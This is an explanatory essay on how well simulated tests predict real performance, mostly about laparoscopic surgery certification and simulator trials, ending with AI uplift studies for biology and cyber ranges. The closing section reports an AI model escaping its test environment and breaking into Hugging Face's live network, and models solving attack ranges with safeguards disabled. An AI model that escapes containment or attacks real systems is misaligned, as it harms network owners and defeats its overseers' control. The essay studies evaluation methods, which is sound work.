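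Candidates move six plastic rings from one pegboard to another and back, passing each ring from one instrument to the other in mid-air. They cut a marked circle out of gauze, and tighten a ready-made loop around a foam tube at a marked line. In the last two tasks, they stitch closed a slit in a rubber drain, first tying the knot inside the box and then, in the other task, tying it outside and pushing it in.

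In the McGill scoring system, each task rewards speed and deducts points for mistakes:

task score = 100 × (cut-off time − time taken − penalties) ÷ target score

The target score comes from the results of excellent senior trainees. Suppose the cut-off for the ring task is 300 seconds and the target score is 225. A candidate who takes 100 seconds and has 20 penalty points for dropped rings earns 300 − 100 − 20 = 180 points, which is 80% of the target, so the final score is 80. A candidate who takes 120 seconds without dropping anything also scores 80. The score therefore can't distinguish a quick, careless candidate from a slower, careful one, a difference that might matter to a patient.

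Researchers have proposed different pass marks for different purposes. Fried and colleagues report that an average of 54 across the five tasks best separated people considered competent from the rest, whereas a later McGill study proposed 70 for predicting performance at the level of experienced surgeons. The official examination is scored on another scale. *Trends and results of the first five years*, an analysis of early candidates, reports an average manual score of 525, with a standard deviation of 117, and a pass rate of 92 per cent. If the scores followed a bell curve, the pass mark was near 360.

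Gynaecology has followed the American Board of Surgery in requiring FLS. According to OBG Management's *Fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery (FLS) manual skills exam* (2021), residents in obstetrics and gynaecology who graduate after May 2020 must pass the manual test to become certified.

Many residents used to take FLS late in training. Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A Recommendation for FLS Certification for General Surgery Residents* that the surgical board and the FLS committee think residents should ideally pass by the end of their second year, so that they can move on to harder keyhole operations sooner. Passing earlier makes FLS more useful as a step in training, but it also means that any prediction from the score must reach further ahead, because a second-year resident has about three more years of supervised operating before independent practice.

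### FLS scores and real gallbladder operations

Fried and colleagues compared the simulator scores of 19 people with their performance while separating a real gallbladder from the liver. Two trained observers who did not know the scores rated each person in the operating room within two weeks of the simulator test. The correlation between simulator scores and operating room ratings was 0.81, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.56 to 0.92.

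McCluney and colleagues (2007) found 40 people in the McGill records who had taken the FLS tasks and been rated in the operating room within the same six months. Of these, 22 were junior residents, 10 were mid-level residents, and 8 were more experienced, including senior residents and qualified surgeons. FLS scores correlated at 0.77 with the operating-room ratings (95% confidence interval about 0.60 to 0.87). The same research group produced both results, and some people may be in both samples.

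These correlations are high partly because the samples mixed beginners with experts. If simulator scores and operating ratings were unrelated within each group, but experts averaged three standard deviations higher on both, a sample with equal numbers of beginners and experts would still show a correlation of 0.69. Simulator scores would then be useless for choosing between two residents in the same year.

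Experience does not explain the whole relation, however, because simulator scores in both studies still predicted operating ratings after adjustment for level of training. The P value of 0.003 in Fried and colleagues' analysis implies a correlation of about 0.66 among people at the same level. The confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.86, because there were only 19 participants.

McCluney and colleagues also looked for the FLS score that best identified people who operated at least as well as the experienced group. Of those people, 91 per cent reached a cut-off of 70 (its sensitivity), and 86 per cent of the others fell below it (its specificity). In the sample of 40, these percentages are consistent with 10 of 11 people who operated that well and 25 of 29 who didn't. If those counts are right, 4 of the 14 people who reached 70 operated below the experienced level, and the confidence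 interval around the sensitivity runs from about 59 to nearly 100 per cent. The cut-off would probably do somewhat worse in a new group, because the researchers chose it for working best in these 40 people.

Neither study tested whether scores predict later performance, since the two measurements were at most six months apart. *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* followed residents for longer, using a different examination. Residents who passed in their first year tended to get better evaluations in later years, but by the fourth year the difference was significant with only one of the methods the researchers used to set the pass mark. The evaluations were of residents in training, so they provide little evidence about patients' results.

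Surgeons raised similar doubts when Fried presented the McGill work. In the discussion printed with the article, Lawrence Way of San Francisco said it was premature to make big predictions from such limited observations. Fried attributed the unexplained third of the variation in operating ratings to the patient's disease, knowledge of the procedure, recognition of anatomy, and confidence in a real operating room, none of which the box tests.

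*Validity evidence for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) program* (Zendejas, Ruparel and Cook, 2015) reviewed 23 studies of FLS and the McGill system that preceded it. In 17 of them, people with more training scored higher, which is weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. Several studies found that the loop task, the most expensive of the five, did not distinguish levels of experience, and the reviewers suggested dropping it unless better evidence appears. No study had examined whether the examination itself helps or harms trainees or patients. Zendejas and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete for a test that can delay a career, though they do not call FLS scores invalid.

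### Certified surgeons and bile duct injuries

*Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) compared bile duct injury rates for surgeons with and without FLS certification, using American insurance claims for 53,632 keyhole gallbladder removals between July 2009 and December 2010. The certified surgeons had the higher rate, 0.47 against 0.14 per cent, though one might expect a lower one if FLS identified safer surgeons.

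| | FLS-certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 441 | 10,851 |
| Operations | 1,748 | 58,870 |
| Bile duct injuries | 8 | 74 |
| Average age | 38 | 50 |
| Average years in practice | 6 | 21 |

(Some operations involved more than one surgeon, so the operations add up to more than 53,632.)

This difference is not evidence that FLS certification makes surgeons less safe, because the certificate was new and mostly younger surgeons held it, so the comparison cannot separate certification from inexperience. The difference also rests on eight injuries in the certified group, which would have had about two at the uncertified surgeons' rate. From the published counts, the certified surgeons' rate was 3.6 times as high, with an interval from about 1.8 to 7.5 even if all the operations were independent.

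The study makes a large benefit harder to believe. If certification had halved the risk, inexperience would have had to raise it about sevenfold to produce the observed ratio, or three-and-a-half-fold at the lower end of the interval. The study could easily have missed a small benefit. There is also little reason to expect FLS to prevent many of these injuries, because most happen when a surgeon mistakes one duct for another, and the manual tasks contain no anatomy.

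A fairer comparison would use surgeons of the same age, some who graduated just before the requirement and some just after. If young surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.46 per cent of operations, detecting a fall by half would take about 10,200 operations in each group. At four operations per certified surgeon, as in this database, each group would need about 2,600 surgeons.

Experience can also bias such comparisons in the other direction. Japan's video-based certificate in keyhole surgery tends to go to established surgeons. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* used the country's national database to compare operations by certified surgeons with those by others. After partial removal of the stomach, certified surgeons' patients had lower odds of a leak (odds ratio 0.84, 0.72 to 0.96). For rectal operations, the odds ratio for a leak was 0.93, with an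 interval that just includes 1. Deaths did not differ significantly after either operation. The certificate may reflect skill, but its holders have probably also done more operations.

### Predicting among people who have all passed

Like the firefighters' strength test described earlier, FLS may measure an essential skill but predict little among people who have all passed, because their scores are too alike (range restriction).

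Suppose simulator scores correlate at 0.5 with operating performance in a mixed group of trainees. The scores then account for 25 per cent of the variation in performance, and other causes account for 75 per cent. If the standard deviation of the scores is halved, the variation they account for falls to a quarter of what it was, from 25 to 6.25. The variation from other causes stays at 75. The scores now account for 6.25 ÷ 81.25, or 7.7 per cent, and the correlation is the square root of this, about 0.28. The general formula is:

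restricted correlation = r × k ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and k is the standard deviation of scores in the restricted group divided by that in the full group. The formula assumes that each extra point on the simulator brings the same improvement in both groups. That is true in this example, where only the share of the variation that the scores explain has changed. A study would still need almost 100 surgeons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation of 0.28, compared with about 29 for the original 0.5.

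Failing the weakest candidates narrows the range of scores only modestly. Removing the lowest 8 per cent of a bell curve, as in the early FLS results, reduces the standard deviation by about 14 per cent and lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.45. Practice probably narrows the range more. When 23 McGill residents repeated the tasks after an average of 1.6 years, their average score had risen from 50 to 68 and the standard deviation had fallen from 21 to 16. Residents who practise for the examination until they reach a fixed standard will probably have even more similar scores.

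If practice makes people's skill more alike but the test stays as imprecise as before, the correlation falls further than the formula predicts, because more of the remaining differences in scores are due to chance. Fried and colleagues report a reliability of 0.89 when the same people took the test twice. If the test starts with that reliability and a correlation of 0.5, halving the spread of scores in this way would lower the correlation to about 0.18.

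Range restriction weakens a real correlation but does not remove it, so it does not always explain a negative result. If a study of practising surgeons finds a correlation of 0.05, and their scores are half as spread out as those of all candidates, the correlation among all candidates would still be only about 0.10. Researchers who attribute a negative result to range restriction should therefore report the standard deviation of scores for both groups.

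### Ratings from residency and later complications

American residency programmes also rate their trainees over several years and report these "milestone" ratings to the national accrediting body. The ratings cover medical knowledge, patient care, communication and professionalism as well as technical skill. Because they are based on work with patients, one might expect them to predict later results better than a one-hour test on a box trainer.

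Kendrick and colleagues (2023) compared the final-year ratings of 701 general surgery residents with the results of 12,400 higher-risk operations they performed in their first two years of practice. Complications followed 23 per cent of operations by surgeons rated proficient and 22 per cent by those rated not yet proficient (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.88 to 1.08). Severe complications and deaths were also about equally common in the two groups, and ratings of technical performance alone predicted outcomes no better.

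This null result is fairly precise, unlike many in this field. The interval excludes a difference between the two groups as large as the nearly threefold one in the Michigan bypass study. Random variation in complications can't explain the result either, because it widens the interval without shrinking the difference. Errors in the ratings do shrink the difference, because they put some skilled surgeons in the lower group and some weaker ones in the higher group. The study therefore shows that these ratings predict early complications poorly, but it doesn't show that skill at graduation has no effect on them.

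Some programmes rate trainees more generously than others, which is a source of error. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, dealt with this by comparing each trainee with the average for the same programme. They studied 327 new vascular surgeons and 4,213 operations to repair aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery) from inside the vessel. They used only the 15 of the 31 ratings that experts had judged relevant to this operation.

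Higher ratings predicted fewer major complications only among surgeons from programmes with low average ratings. Where the programme's average was 3.5 out of 5, each extra point was associated with half the odds of a major complication (odds ratio 0.50, 0.26 to 0.95). At a typical average of 4, the odds ratio was 0.92 and not significant. At 4.25 it was 1.24, so better-rated trainees had slightly more complications, though this could easily be due to chance.

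Smith and colleagues suggest that raters in programmes with low averages use the whole scale, while raters elsewhere give nearly everyone high marks, which would be range restriction caused by the raters. But the positive result applies to few programmes. If averages follow a bell curve, only about one programme in twelve is at or below 3.5. A full point is also about three standard deviations among trainees in the same programme, so a more typical difference would lower the odds by about 20 per cent. The median was only eight operations per surgeon, so the result needs repeating before a programme uses it to decide who needs extra training.

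Ratings predict a later outcome better when it resembles what the raters observed. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that primary care doctors with higher ratings for professionalism and communication got better reports from patients in their first year of practice. The patients were judging much the same behaviour as the supervisors had.

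Researchers could test FLS scores in a similar way. The bile duct study linked certificates to insurance claims through each surgeon's national identification number, and the same method could link numerical scores to a surgical registry. Researchers could then compare surgeons who graduated in the same year, which would remove most of the difference in experience. If the pooled correlation of 0.24 with patient outcomes holds for FLS, and the surgeons' scores are half as spread out as those in the pooled studies, the expected correlation would be only about 0.12, and the study would need more than 500 surgeons to detect it.

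## Randomized trials of simulator training

Transfer trials test whether simulator training makes trainees better at operating. Researchers randomly assign some trainees to train on a simulator, then compare how well both groups operate. A correlation between simulator scores and later operating performance can't show that the training helped, because trainees who score well may have been better to begin with.

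### How a transfer trial works

Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, described the first blinded trial of this kind with a virtual-reality simulator. They first tested 16 surgical residents at Yale on spatial ability, depth perception and simulator skill. The two groups did not differ significantly, but with eight people in each, this is weak evidence that they were equally able. Randomly allocated groups of that size would differ in ability by at least half a standard deviation in about a third of trials.

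A real operation makes a better baseline test. In *Randomized clinical trial of virtual reality simulation for laparoscopic skills training* (Grantcharov, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2004), trainees removed one gallbladder before randomization and another after the training period. If scores on the two operations correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half of the variance in the second, so the trial needs about half as many trainees.

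The Yale researchers randomized residents within each year of training, which kept the mix of junior and senior residents similar across groups. The training group practised one simulator task, placing a virtual ball precisely with one hand and touching it with an electrosurgical hook in the other. They practised until they matched the average scores of four experienced surgeons twice in a row, rather than for a fixed number of hours. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour each.

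When trainees must practice until they reach a fixed skill level, slow learners get more practice instead of finishing less skilled. Having a target may also improve performance. In *Laparoscopic simulation training with proficiency targets improves practice and performance* (2010), interns who had targets and progress reports were rated about 0.4 to 1 standard deviation higher than other interns in early gallbladder operations.

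Within two weeks of finishing the training, each Yale resident separated a real gallbladder from the liver. Neither the supervising surgeons nor the two surgeons who rated videos of the operations knew who had trained on the simulator. The raters watched without sound and recorded for each minute whether any of eight defined errors had occurred.

The trained residents averaged 1.19 errors and the untrained residents 7.38. The trained group was also 29 per cent faster, though not significantly, which left fewer minutes in which errors could be recorded. Per minute, the untrained group still made about 4.4 times as many errors.

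The evidence on injuries is weaker. The untrained group had five gallbladder injuries and the trained group had one, with a published P value below 0.04. That value comes from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few events. If each injury happened in a different operation, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a P value of 0.12.

### What random allocation settles

Random allocation makes it unlikely that talent or motivation explains a large difference between the groups, so the training probably caused it. But the Yale trial can't separate the effect of simulator practice from the effect of coaching, because an instructor supervised every session and pointed out errors.

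A successful trial also does not show that the score at the end of training predicts who will operate well. All eight trained residents had reached the same standard, so their final scores could hardly distinguish between them. Pooling the two groups would not solve this, because the difference between the groups would raise the correlation between scores and operating performance, as mixing beginners with experts did in the FLS studies.

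Researchers can test whether simulator scores predict operative performance only by comparing people within each group, and most transfer trials have too few people per group to do this. With eight residents, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.9.

### Larger gains in operating scores

Larsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery*, trained gynaecology registrars to perform a keyhole salpingectomy (removal of a fallopian tube) on a simulator. The registrars repeated the whole operation until they reached an expert standard twice in a row, which took a median of 28 attempts and about seven hours. They then performed their first real salpingectomy, with a supervisor who could give only spoken instructions.

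On the 10-to-50-point rating scale, the trained group's median score was 33 and the control group's was 23. In an earlier study using the same scale, novices scored 24, surgeons who had done 20 to 50 keyhole operations scored 33, and experts scored 39. Judging by these ratings alone, seven hours of practice seem to have improved skill as much as doing at least 20 operations.

Conditions in this trial were close to ideal for skills to transfer from the simulator. The simulated and real operations were the same, and the researchers excluded patients with previous surgery in the lower abdomen, serious illness or a high body mass index. They also excluded one trainee who did not finish the simulator course, which favours the training, but one person could not explain a gap of ten points.

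The FLS box trainer doesn't closely resemble any particular operation. In *FLS Simulator Training to Proficiency Improves Laparoscopic Performance in the Operating Room* (2009), a thesis on a trial published the following year, Sroka tested whether practice on the trainer improves real gallbladder removal. He rated 19 junior residents at baseline and randomized the 17 who scored 15 or less on GOALS, which runs from 5 to 25. People chosen for low scores tend to do better next time even without training, because some of them had an unusually bad day. This would raise the control group's scores too, so it can't explain why the trained group improved more.

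| Trial | Trainees analysed | Training | Result in the operating room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour and colleagues | 16 | One task, to an expert standard | 1.19 errors against 7.38 |
| Grantcharov and colleagues | 16 | Six tasks, ten times each | Better times, error scores and economy of movement |
| Larsen and colleagues | 21 | Simulated salpingectomy, to an expert standard | 33 points against 23; 12 minutes against 24 |
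| Sroka | 16 | FLS tasks, to a fixed standard | Improvement from novice to intermediate level |

The results for Grantcharov's trial come from a literature review, *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*. Four of the trial's 20 original participants are missing from the analysis, which is a lot for a trial of this size.

### What the control groups did

In all four trials, the control group had no extra training. The trials therefore show that several hours of practice are better than none, but not that a simulator is better than cheaper training of the same length.

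*The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 randomized trials of virtual-reality training for gallbladder removal. Thirteen compared it only with no additional training, four only with another kind of simulation, and one with both. Compared with no additional training, virtual-reality training raised OSATS scores by 6.2 points and shortened the task by 8.4 minutes, but it did not significantly change GOALS scores. Its results did not differ significantly from those of other simulators, such as box trainers.

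Eleven of the 18 trials tested people on pigs or pig organs instead of patients. The pooled OSATS result comes from three trials with 97 participants, and only one of those trials, with about 18 people, was in a real operating room. The pooled result is therefore mostly evidence that training transfers to another practice setting.

Newer trials do not always fill these gaps. In *Laparoscopic training on virtual-reality simulators or live pigs*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assigned 36 residents to six hours of simulator practice, surgery on live pigs, or lectures and videos. This comparison is more useful for someone planning a course, but the final test was on a pig's liver rather than a patient.

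Researchers can also give both groups the same teaching and add simulator practice for only one. In *Simulation-based training improves the operative performance*, all 17 residents took a course on hernia repair before they were randomly allocated, so a difference between the groups is harder to attribute to the course.

### Trials that counted complications

One of the few trials with patient outcomes also involved hernia repair. In *Simulation-based mastery learning improves patient outcomes in laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, Zendejas, Cook and colleagues (2011) randomized 50 residents at the Mayo Clinic after a baseline operation. The training group studied online material and practised on a model of the groin until they matched their instructors' average time of two minutes. The residents performed 219 repairs on 146 patients during the study.

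Trained residents took 34 minutes for a repair and the others 48, after correction for how much of it the resident did. Their GOALS ratings were also higher, at 21.9 against 18.3 on a 30-point version of the scale. The raw figures for patients appear in MDedge's *Simulator Tops Standard Training for Laparoscopic Hernia Repair*:

| | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Complications during surgery | 7% | 29% |
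| Complications afterwards | 9% | 26% |
| Overnight stay | 7% | 21% |

These differences are large. If each group treated half the patients, the confidence interval for the 17-point difference in later complications would run from about 5 to 29 points, without adjusting for patients treated by the same resident.

The adjusted results are less believable than the raw ones. The adjusted odds ratios are 0.14 for complications during surgery, 0.04 for later complications and 0 for an overnight stay. An odds ratio of 0 would mean that no trained resident's patient stayed overnight, but 7 per cent did. The model adjusted for the supervisor, the resident's share of the work, the difficulty of the repair, the year of training and the patient's other illnesses. That is too many adjustments for a stable estimate when the trained group had perhaps half a dozen events. The raw odds ratio for later complications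 is about 0.28.

The complications were also mostly minor. They included tears in the lining of the abdomen, collections of fluid and difficulty passing urine (urinary retention). At least urinary retention was a planned outcome, since the registration text in Veeva's *mastery learning inguinal hernia repair* lists it as a secondary aim.

The SIMULATE trial tested simulator training in ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin telescope through the bladder into the ureter, the tube from the kidney. It recruited 94 urology residents in several countries who had each done no more than ten of these procedures. *Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes* (2022) reports that residents with simulator training had higher OSATS scores, fewer complications overall and fewer injuries to the ureter.

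SIMULATE is stronger evidence than a trial at a single hospital because a local teacher or supervisor is less likely to explain the result. But the researchers set out to test whether simulation brings residents to proficiency sooner, and they emphasize other benefits. According to the ISRCTN registry, the training was a two- to three-day course with virtual reality, bench models and, where available, cadavers, and it covered both technical and non-technical skills. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from better handling of the instruments.

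### Cataract surgery

Much more patient data exist for eye surgery, because trainees perform many short, similar operations. In cataract surgery, the surgeon removes the clouded lens but leaves most of the thin capsule around it to hold an artificial lens. A tear in the back of the capsule is a complication that is easy to count and closely related to technique.

The OLIMPICS trial (2021) randomized about 50 trainee eye surgeons in four African countries to a five-day simulation course or to ordinary training alone. Over the following year, the lens capsule tore in about 8 per cent of the trained group's operations and 27 per cent of the control group's. The trained surgeons also performed more than twice as many operations, so some of the difference may come from extra practice on patients. If the course led to those extra operations, random allocation still supports crediting it with the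 whole difference. The benefit might be smaller in a hospital where every trainee gets the same number of cases.

Ferris and colleagues (2020) conducted an observational study using British records of almost 18,000 operations by 265 trainees in their first two years. Between 2009 and 2015, as virtual-reality eye simulators were spreading, the rate of capsule tears fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent among trainees with access to a simulator, and from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent among those without.

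The group without simulator access makes a general improvement in British cataract surgery a less likely explanation. However, the trainees with access started with a worse rate than the others and ended with about the same rate. Their hospitals may have had more room to improve, or an unusually bad first year. The hospitals may also have changed their teaching in other ways when they bought the simulator.

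A randomized trial could settle this with a realistic number of trainees. Detecting a fall from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent would take about 2,000 operations in each group if patients' outcomes were independent. If each trainee did 67 operations, the average among the British trainees, and the intraclass correlation among patients of the same trainee were 0.01, about 50 trainees in each group would be enough.

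### Pooled results for patients

By May 2011, researchers had published 50 studies of how simulation training in health care affected patients, covering at least 3,221 trainees and 16,742 patients. Most were of nonsurgical procedures, such as endoscopy, managing a patient's airway and inserting a catheter into a large vein. In 33 comparisons of simulation training with no training, the pooled benefit was 0.47 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.63). In nine comparisons with other kinds of teaching, it was 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.78).

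An effect of 0.47 is usually called small to moderate, but by a standard conversion it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.43. That would cut a complication rate of 20 per cent to about 10 per cent. The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because only 14 of the 50 studies used the right unit of analysis and many of the others treated patients of the same trainee as independent.

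McGaghie and colleagues take a more favourable view, concluding that simulation can improve patient care and health and repay its costs. Their qualitative review draws on sustained research programmes. It is good evidence of what a committed team can achieve, but a hospital that buys a simulator and leaves it unused should not expect the same results.

In a narrower meta-analysis, Vermylen and colleagues compared simulator training that required trainees to reach a set standard with simulator training that did not. Requiring the standard had a large effect on skill. Its effects on behaviour in practice and on patients were favourable but small, and few studies had measured either. These small effects are consistent with the larger one from 2011, because here the comparison group had used simulators too. They also found no feature of the teaching, such as the type of simulator or the source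 of feedback, that significantly affected how much skill people acquired.

### Why the benefit shrinks before it reaches patients

Supervisors prevent much of the harm that an unskilled trainee would otherwise do. In the Yale trial, supervisors took over the instruments six times, always from residents without simulator training. Larsen and colleagues argue that supervisors should prevent this harm, since a patient operated on by a supervised novice is owed the same result as the supervisor's own patients. If supervisors fully achieved this, a trial would find no difference in complications, however much simulator training had improved the trainees.

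Suppose untrained residents make a dangerous error in 12 per cent of operations and trained ones in 4 per cent. Supervisors correct nine out of ten of these errors in time, and another 5 per cent of patients have complications for unrelated reasons. The complication rates would then be 6.2 and 5.4 per cent, a difference of less than one percentage point, even though untrained residents make three times as many dangerous errors. A trial would need about 180 operations in each group to detect the difference in errors, and about 13,400 to detect the difference in complications.

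Most transfer trials are much smaller. *Simulator training and residents' first laparoscopic hysterectomy* (Jokinen, Mikkola and Härkki, 2019) compared the surgical outcomes of 20 residents, half of whom had practised on a simulator, in their first keyhole removal of the womb. With ten operations in each group, even four complications in the control group and none in the trained group would not be a statistically significant difference. The cataract figures show that, for some operations, there are enough trainees for a trial of patient outcomes. Larsen and colleagues thought such a trial would need far more trainees than exist, which is probably true of salpingectomy in one region of Denmark.

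The advantage also shrinks as the control group gains experience. Suppose a beginner's first operation carries a 15 per cent risk of complications, of which 10 percentage points are due to inexperience, and this excess halves with every ten operations. If simulator practice has the same effect as the first 20 operations, it lowers the average risk from 12.5 to 6.9 per cent over a surgeon's first ten operations, but only from 6.5 to 5.4 per cent over the first 100.

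That smaller difference still means about one fewer complication per trainee. Three-quarters of the benefit comes in the first 20 operations, so a trial has to count complications from the trainee's first patient.

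## Simulated harmful tasks, for which no real outcome can be collected

Transfer trials can follow trainees into the operating room because the trainees will operate on patients anyway. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network can't observe the real act, so they use substitute tasks. A human uplift study compares participants who can use a language model, such as ChatGPT, with participants who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Uplift is the improvement in performance due to the model.

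Checking scores on simulated harmful tasks against real outcomes would require a record of real attempts to cause harm, showing how often people succeeded with and without AI help. Surgery has comparable records because surgeons perform the real task every day under their own names and hospitals record both good and bad results, but almost none of these conditions hold for harmful tasks.

### Why there is no criterion

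Researchers are not allowed to ask anyone to carry out a real harmful task, such as an attack. An ethics board can approve a trainee's first gallbladder removal because the patient needs the operation and a supervisor can take over. An attack has no such benefit, and a supervisor might not be able to stop the harm once it had begun.

Waiting for real attempts would not help much, because they are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts succeed without AI help and 2 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 2,300 attempts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

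The people who make such attempts are also hidden, and they probably differ from volunteers. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. When the population of interest is malicious, researchers instead recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. The bias could go in either direction, since an attacker may persist for years but also has to work in secret. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting from AI, whereas organized groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have.

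Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded, so nobody knows the success rate even without AI. If investigators knew of 20 attempts and all had failed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate would be about 14 per cent. If another 180 people had tried and failed unnoticed, counting them would lower the limit to 1.5 per cent.

No registry links a person's score in a study to what that person does later. Following the participants would be intrusive and almost certainly useless. If one person in a million attempted such an attack each year, the chance that any of 153 participants would attempt one over 50 years would be less than 1 per cent.

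Finally, researchers can't always publish what they find. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, nine had been published and four were under review. The other three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that AI developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task. If researchers withhold the most alarming results because publishing them would be dangerous, the public evidence will understate the risk.

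### What the largest laboratory trial tested

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on work of this kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but not in the tasks.

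The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with language models making completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

The trial had too little statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people in each group.

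After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 per cent.

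The language-model group also made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, the steps gave more information than nine completions could. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing whether uplift occurred. But without a comparison group, a description can't show whether people would have done just as well without AI.

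Even a much larger version of the trial would have tested only part of the path from a person with a language model to serious harm:

| Link in the chain | What the trial did |
|---|---|
| Someone decides to try | Assumed it, by recruiting and paying participants |
| The person gets materials and a laboratory | Left it out, by providing both |
| The model agrees to help | Made it easier, by using models without safety classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests |
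| The person completes separate tasks | Tested it, with harmless materials |
| The person combines the tasks into one project | Did not test it |
| The project works with dangerous materials and in secret | Did not test it |
| People come to harm | Did not test it |

In Kane's terms, the trial provides evidence for scoring and some for generalization, but extrapolation to a real attack remains an assumption. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They also describe their results as showing a gap between computer-based tests and "real-world utility", which slightly overstates what the trial shows. A fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied is still a simulation, although it is much closer to the real task than a written test.

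*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a template for limiting claims to what a study tested. Here, the claim would be roughly that among novices near Boston, access to mid-2025 language models over eight weeks changed completion of three laboratory tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. Claims about other people, newer models or real attacks would need more evidence.

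### Simulated networks and real break-ins

Simulated computer attacks come closer to having a real outcome to compare scores with. Criminals and spies break into networks often enough to provide evidence about real attacks, and the owner of a real network can authorize a test attack. Many cyber tests also score an AI system working alone, so researchers can run the same system again on another target.

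The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in three of ten attempts in spring 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten.

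The range had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real companies often have, and imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Because of these limits, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders.

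AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

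The model defeated this network in all twelve runs, which shows that it can do so reliably. The 95 per cent interval for its success rate is about 74 to 100 per cent. But repeated runs on one network, like extra raters for one video, provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways Zero Energy still differed from a real company. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features. The network was small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services that most organizations depend on. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

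Most of these differences made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. The same score could therefore overstate the danger to a bank and understate it for a small firm with old software.

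Some evidence comes from real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a reason to emphasize the threat, but these incidents show that AI systems can carry out attacks outside a simulation.

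In the Hugging Face incident, a system undergoing a test went on to attack a real target, which comes unusually close to providing a real outcome to check test scores against. But the incident can't show how well test scores predict attacks, because researchers would need systems with a range of scores and a record of both their failures and their successes on real networks.

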